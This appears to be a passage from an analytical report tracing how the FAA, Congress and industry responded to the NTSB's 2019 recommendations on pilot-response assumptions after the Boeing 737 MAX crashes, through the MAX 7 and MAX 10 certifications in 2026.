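The FAA concluded that pulling the stick shaker's circuit breaker was riskier than leaving the shaker on, and kept the step out of the checklist. It also argued that the Airspeed Unreliable procedure was already long enough. These are good reasons not to have pilots pull the breaker, but most of them would not apply to a switch within easy reach. Congress later required a way to silence false stall warnings.

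In a draft directive, the European regulator EASA (2020) declined to adopt the FAA's order and proposed its own, which included fitting colored caps to the stick shaker circuit breakers. The caps would make the breakers easier for pilots to find if they needed to pull them. The FAA had acknowledged that such differences between regulators were common. As the authority responsible for the design, the FAA had to consider crews worldwide, while EASA could judge the procedure for its own airlines and their training.

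### How far the FAA had answered the NTSB

The NTSB commented in September 2020, after the FAA had published its proposed changes but before it had approved them. Claims Journal reported that Sumwalt called the work on MCAS "positive progress" toward meeting the NTSB's recommendation on flight control inputs that pilots had not made. He described the new pilot procedures as "generally consistent with the intent" of another recommendation. His praise covered only the MAX, and "progress" did not mean that the FAA had finished.

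Victims' families were less satisfied. In a filing on the same day, they argued that Boeing had not fixed the airplane's underlying aerodynamic problem and had added complexity that might cause new failures. They asked for a full aerodynamic review and, much like the NTSB, for a simpler alerting system that would not overwhelm pilots.

The FAA lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, and published a summary of its review the same day. In the summary, the agency commented on each recommendation and said its formal replies to the NTSB would follow separately.

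| Recommendation | What the NTSB wanted | The FAA's comment in November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Boeing reassesses the MAX, considering all alerts and indications | It had reviewed the integrated safety assessment, including hazard classifications and pilot response, and assessed the new procedures |
| A-19-11 | Other manufacturers do the same for their airplanes | It was developing a plan, to be completed after other reviews had reported |
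| A-19-12 | The FAA tells foreign regulators about A-19-11 | Almost the same comment as on A-19-11 |
| A-19-13 | Methods for testing assumptions about pilots | It would consider this in a wider plan for research and possible rule changes |
| A-19-14 | Rules and guidance that use those methods | Same comment as on A-19-13 |
| A-19-15 | Design standards for diagnostic tools | Same comment as on A-19-13 |
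| A-19-16 | A requirement to fit the tools | Same comment as on A-19-13 |

Fourteen months after the NTSB's letter, the FAA could cite specific work on only one of the seven recommendations. Some delay was reasonable, since research into pilot behavior takes time and the agency was waiting for several other reviews. The delay on A-19-12 is harder to excuse, because it asked the FAA only to notify other regulators and encourage them to act. In its comment, the FAA described its plans for reassessing airplanes but did not mention any such notice.

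### The Senate's finding on reaction-time tests

A month later, the Senate Commerce Committee released a staff report on its 20-month investigation of aviation safety, which drew on information from 57 whistleblowers. The staff found that during the MAX's recertification, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator testing of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. They said this happened in at least one official test and that at least one FAA test pilot appeared to have been complicit.

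One whistleblower had run an informal test of the four-second reaction time that Boeing assumed. Three crews faced a runaway stabilizer in a simulator of the older 737 NG, which has no MCAS. They took 7, 9 and 11 seconds to identify the problem, and between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it. The nose dropped each time, but all three crews recovered. With only three crews and a different airplane, the test is weak evidence of how MAX pilots would do on average, but its results are consistent with the earlier evidence that four seconds was too short.

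The staff acknowledged gaps in their work. The FAA had been slow to produce documents, partly because of criminal investigations, and had made fewer than half of the requested employees available for interview. The staff could not determine how much the wider problems they had found at the FAA had affected the MAX's certification.

Improper influence on a reaction-time test matters less for the redesigned MCAS than it would have for the original, where a slow response could be fatal. The FAA approved the redesign on the basis that no failure would require an immediate response. Such influence does more damage to confidence in the testing. The FAA handled every approval of the MCAS changes itself instead of delegating any to Boeing, and spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. But Boeing still produced most of the data and ran most of the tests. The FAA did about 50 hours of its own flight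 and simulator testing and analyzed more than 4,000 hours of company tests. If a manufacturer can influence the tests of its own assumptions about pilots, the methods the NTSB asked for in A-19-13 will also need rules about who runs the tests.

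## Changes to law, guidance and aircraft, 2020 to 2026

In December 2020, the same month that the Senate staff published their findings, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which ordered the FAA to overhaul how it certifies airliners. Elias (2021) summarizes the law for the Congressional Research Service in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The act also made it illegal to put undue pressure on company employees who do certification work for the FAA, and repealed parts of a 2018 law that had required the agency to streamline its approvals. Several other provisions addressed the same issues as the NTSB's recommendations but were legally binding.

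### What Congress required

Section 119(c) gave the FAA 30 days to begin an expert review of the assumptions that it and manufacturers made about pilots. The reviewers had to examine pilots' response times, including after failures that set off "multiple, and possibly conflicting, warnings and alerts", and consider how much skill and training vary around the world. They also had to check whether safety assessments accounted for how new technology interacts with unchanged parts of an older design. The FAA then had to report to Congress, tell foreign regulators about the report, encourage them to check their own rules against it, and issue any regulations it judged necessary for safety.

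The law set a start date for the review but no end date. The report was due within 30 days of the end of the review, but the review was to end only when the FAA submitted the report. The FAA appears not to have published any findings, so the public cannot tell what the reviewers concluded or whether they finished.

Section 119(a) added 49 U.S.C. 44743(b), which bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has shown that it used realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must base these times on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus among human factors experts. This ban is the most direct legal check on assumptions like Boeing's, but it takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues the regulations that are supposed to follow from the expert review.

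Section 115(b) covers amended type certificates, the route Boeing used to certify the MAX. It requires the FAA to write rules under which each significant design change needs a new safety assessment that uses realistic response times. The manufacturer would have to update the assessment whenever it made a further significant change. Boeing had not revised its written assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Manufacturers would also have to give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind each assessment. Such a rule might have alerted the FAA to the test pilot's ten-second response.

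Congress also barred the FAA from certifying new airliner designs without a crew alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps pilots decide what to do first. This is close to what the NTSB recommended in A-19-16, with the large exception that the requirement does not apply to airplanes already in service.

### New guidance, but no agreed method

An official committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process in early 2020 recommended testing multiple failures against the skills crews could be expected to have, and using the results in the safety analysis. It also wanted manufacturers to share their assumptions with airlines, whose experience could show whether the assumptions were right. The FAA responded that it would evaluate existing rules, policy and industry standards on how people and machines interact.

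EASA went further in 2022, proposing a certification memorandum on human factors in functional hazard assessments. FlightGlobal reported that EASA had found most applicants "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that their assumptions about crews are valid. Boeing's weak evidence was therefore not unusual in the industry, which supports the NTSB's decision to look beyond the MAX.

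The memorandum focuses on failures that a manufacturer rates as less severe because it expects the crew to deal with them. EASA wanted manufacturers to analyze how pilots would recognize, interpret and respond to these failures, and what new hazards pilots' mistakes might create. Manufacturers would have to follow a documented process and keep traceable evidence. The less confidence a manufacturer had in an assumption, the more closely it would have to examine it.

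The FAA published a draft revision of its 1988 advisory circular on system safety, AC 25.1309, in December 2022 and issued the final version in August 2024. It revised the circular to align American guidance with Europe's. Alignment alone could not supply the method the NTSB had asked for, because EASA had concluded in its memorandum that the European guidance also lacked a structured way to validate assumptions about pilots.

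A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), which included human factors specialists from aircraft and avionics companies, reviewed a dozen documents on the MAX, including the NTSB's report. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023), the group judged that existing methods or guidance already met many of the recommendations. But on the NTSB's main point, it acknowledged that no guidance explained how to validate the assumptions about crews in a functional hazard assessment.

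The group also agreed with much of what the NTSB wanted. It called for tests of how crews respond to a single system and to the whole flight deck, including parts that a design change had not altered. It wanted manufacturers to measure realistic response times with representative pilots and to allow for surprise.

The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop the methods with industry's help, whereas GAMA wanted industry to develop them and the FAA to refer to them in its guidance. GAMA cited an FAA order under which the agency approves a manufacturer's data, not its analytical technique. Manufacturers know their systems best and hold most of the test results, but a milder hazard classification can save them a redesign, so there is a good case for having someone else decide what evidence is adequate.

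The working group followed up one of its own recommendations in GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), which it sent to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators. The paper concerns a gap in FAA guidance, which let a manufacturer assume a "qualified flightcrew" without explaining who would count as one in a test.

### How well researchers can predict pilots

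The FAA commissioned research on what data it could use. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, interviewed ten FAA staff and reviewed the scientific literature for the US Transportation Department's Volpe Center. They found no valid method or data source for reliably predicting what pilots will do in actual operations. Manufacturers sometimes measure response times and error rates but rarely publish them.

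Older studies suggest that pilots need more than four seconds to respond. In simulator research from the early 1980s, pilots took two to three seconds to notice an alert that called for immediate action, five to six to decide what to do, and one to two to start doing it, for a total of eight to eleven seconds. The original MCAS would have moved the stabilizer about 2.2 of its maximum 2.5 degrees in the first eight seconds. The pilots in the simulator were also responding to an explicit alert, and MCAS had no alert of its own.

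The figures for other situations are very different. In early tests of a collision-avoidance system, pilots took between one and seven seconds to respond to an instruction to climb or descend. A later prototype warned pilots of the conflict 40 seconds beforehand, and they responded in less than two seconds. For the 2009 Hudson River ditching, the NTSB allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognize the bird strike and loss of thrust and choose a course of action, though it cited no data for the figure.

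The study closest to the problem of confusing automation is a French simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues (2015). Sixteen pilots had to speed up and descend in a way that made the automation level the airplane off to avoid an unacceptable speed. Only seven worked out what was happening and slowed down, after an average of 18 seconds. When the researchers added cues showing that a pilot's input conflicted with the automation, all the pilots responded correctly, and faster. The pilots came from an aerospace engineering school and some had little experience with automation, so the times may not apply to airline crews. Still, the improvement is some of the best evidence for the kind of diagnostic tool the NTSB wanted in A-19-15.

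Cardosi and colleagues warned against turning such results into a standard response time or a probability of error, because pilots vary, the task and surroundings affect their performance, and they perform close to their best in a simulator. They proposed a repository of pilot performance data instead, perhaps drawing on airline safety reports with identifying details removed, although cost and existing confidentiality agreements might be obstacles. They also listed managing failures as they develop among the gaps in research. In early 2024 the FAA was still compiling data on pilot performance.

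Choosing pilots for operational evaluations is also difficult. Congress required manufacturers to use airline pilots of varying experience, including some from foreign carriers. FAA staff welcomed the airline pilots, but several were wary of including those from foreign carriers, because the agency does not control their training and would not know how to interpret a failure by one of them. One study had found that crews working in English as a second language took longer to deal with malfunctions.

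These complications matter for a test that typically uses two or three airline crews. But airlines around the world fly American airliners, and both MAX crashes involved foreign carriers. If foreign crews' results vary more, the FAA needs to test more crews. The results would look more consistent if it left foreign crews out, but they wouldn't be any more relevant.

### Two candidate methods

A manufacturer can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to search systematically for places where its design depends on a pilot's response time, even if nobody can predict that time reliably. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including software and people, with the commands each gives and the feedback it receives. Finally, they ask how each command could be dangerous if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long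 or never came, and what might cause that.

Analysts applying STPA to MCAS would consider a nose-down command when the airplane was not near a stall, with a false AOA reading as a possible cause. They would also consider a crew not using the cutout switches, perhaps because the stick shaker and airspeed messages suggested a different problem. Traditional analysis usually starts from a component that breaks, while STPA can also reveal accidents in which every part works as designed.

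*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-sponsored trial. About 20 FAA experts, along with specialists from EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the UN's civil aviation agency, applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. They were not told about problems that had later emerged in service until they compared their results with them. They found real flaws that the original teams had missed. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice.

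The flaws are better evidence than the participants' opinion about the MAX, which they formed years after the crashes had revealed what to look for. The trial did not cover a full certification project, and the people who reported it had an interest in the outcome: Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors. The results justify a larger trial with independent evaluators, but not yet a requirement to use the method.

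According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the FAA also had no guidance for manufacturers who wanted to submit an assessment based on STPA, and its staff lacked experience in reviewing such assessments. Participants noted that a manufacturer that finds new hazards with a more powerful method has little reason to tell a regulator that does not require the method, because the disclosure could delay certification.

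*Validating Assumptions About Pilot Recognition*, a paper given by Lima, Fernandes and Cardoso Junior at a 2024 aeronautics conference, offers a narrower method, presented as a response to A-19-13. The method uses the Perceptual Cycle Model, a psychological account of decision-making in which people use a mental template to interpret what they notice, act on that interpretation, and revise the template according to what happens next. An analyst applies this cycle to four stages of the response to a failure: the first reaction, the diagnosis, the check on whether the diagnosis was right, and the return to stable flight.

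The paper applied it to a fictitious false AOA reading during a climb, modeled on past accidents. This example tested the assumption that the warnings would lead pilots to the right procedure in time, with a workload no greater than that of a "major" failure. At the second stage, the same symptoms fitted at least three diagnoses: a runaway stabilizer, unreliable airspeed or an altitude disagreement. Even after the pilots had stopped the unwanted pitch movements, the remaining messages could make them doubt their choice. The paper concluded that the assumption failed and that the designer should improve the indications and procedures or reclassify the failure.

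This exercise addresses what Boeing's simulator test left out, and a manufacturer could do it cheaply before building anything. But the researchers answered their own questions about a failure whose outcome they already knew, and they called for a review by more pilots and human factors experts. The method also doesn't measure how long pilots take to respond. It may be most useful for choosing which failures to test with airline crews in a simulator.

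### The MAX 7, the MAX 10 and the existing fleet

While this research continued, Boeing was seeking approval for two more MAX versions, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. The 2020 Act's crew-alerting requirement was due to take effect in December 2022, before either was ready. Congress waived the deadline for both that month. In return, Shepardson of Reuters reported, it required airlines to retrofit existing airplanes with the MAX 10's safety improvements within three years of that model's certification.

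The waiver exempted the 737 MAX from a requirement that the airplane's own crashes had prompted, but there is a reasonable argument for keeping the cockpits alike. Pilots can move between closely related models on a single qualification, and research cited by Cardosi and colleagues treats similar displays and emergency procedures as a condition for this. A MAX 10 with a very different alerting system could have created new confusion.

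Congress instead asked for two improvements. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes*, a notice published on December 15, 2025, lists them as a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a way for pilots to turn off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalent features. "Synthetic" means the airplane calculates an AOA value from other measurements. The software can compare this value with the two sensors' readings to help identify a faulty sensor. Critics in 2020 had hoped a third source of AOA data would serve a similar purpose.

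In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), Bill Quashnock, the company's deputy chief 737 pilot, said that pilots with an AOA problem had to run through "an extensive checklist" and that the new system would significantly simplify it. Boeing also expects the system to make false air data less likely. This addresses a cause of the multiple-alert problem, because a bad reading that the system rejects cannot set off a series of warnings elsewhere. The system helps less with failures that start in other systems, where pilots would still have to work out the cause from the alerts.

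The shutoff settles the 2020 dispute over the stick shaker's circuit breaker because it will give pilots a purpose-built way to silence false alarms.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026. In its statement, the FAA (2026) said it had required changes to the flight control software and crew alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system, to address the 2020 Act and NTSB recommendations. It did not specify which recommendations.

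The MAX 10 followed on October 20, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, according to the Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). In *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), Ryan reports that the test program included nearly 1,000 flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. Ryan calls the airplane the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, although Congress had exempted it from the general alerting requirement, and the Act's ban on unrealistic response times depends on regulations that were to follow the expert review.

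Earlier in October, the FAA had decided that a software fault affecting automated navigation during certain missed approaches, in which pilots break off a landing, was not a safety concern. It based this decision on how clear the indications to the crew were. The FAA was still relying on pilots to notice and handle a fault, although a navigation error gives them more time than a stabilizer pushing the nose down after takeoff.

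The MAX 10's approval set two deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate, which every new airplane needs before entering service, to any MAX whose design lacks the two improvements. From October 2029, no MAX may operate without them. In its 2025 notice, the FAA said it would review the changes for the other MAX models, make sure Boeing gave airlines instructions in time, and monitor the retrofit of US-registered airplanes. Until the 2029 deadline, passengers may still fly on a MAX in which a single bad sensor can start a stick shaker that the crew has no approved way to silence, although MCAS can no longer respond to that reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

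### Where the seven recommendations stand

The NTSB decides whether to close a recommendation after judging the FAA's response, so a change in the law or a new FAA document does not close one automatically. In its MAX 7 statement, the most recent official reference to the NTSB's recommendations, the FAA did not say whether the NTSB had accepted its work. The table lists the latest documented steps relevant to each of the seven recommendations. Congress took some of these steps on its own initiative.

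| Recommendation | Latest documented step | What remained undone or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10: reassess the MAX | The FAA reviewed Boeing's integrated safety assessment before lifting the grounding in November 2020 | Whether the NTSB accepted this as sufficient |
| A-19-11: reassess other airplanes | The FAA said in November 2020 that it was developing a plan; Congress ordered a general review of assumptions that December | Whether manufacturers reassessed each existing model |
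| A-19-12: notify foreign regulators | Congress told the FAA in December 2020 to notify them of the expert review's report | Whether the FAA sent any notice |
| A-19-13: develop validation methods | FAA-sponsored studies by Cardosi and colleagues (February 2024) and Thomas and Van Houdt (July 2024) | An agreed method, tested on a full certification project |
| A-19-14: put the methods into rules and guidance | The FAA issued its revised system safety circular in August 2024 | The methods themselves, which A-19-13 was meant to supply |
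| A-19-15: set standards for diagnostic tools | Cardosi and colleagues listed the management of developing failures as a research gap in February 2024 | A design standard |
| A-19-16: require diagnostic tools | Congress required better crew alerting in designs submitted for approval since December 27, 2020 | Airplanes already in service, and older designs still in production |
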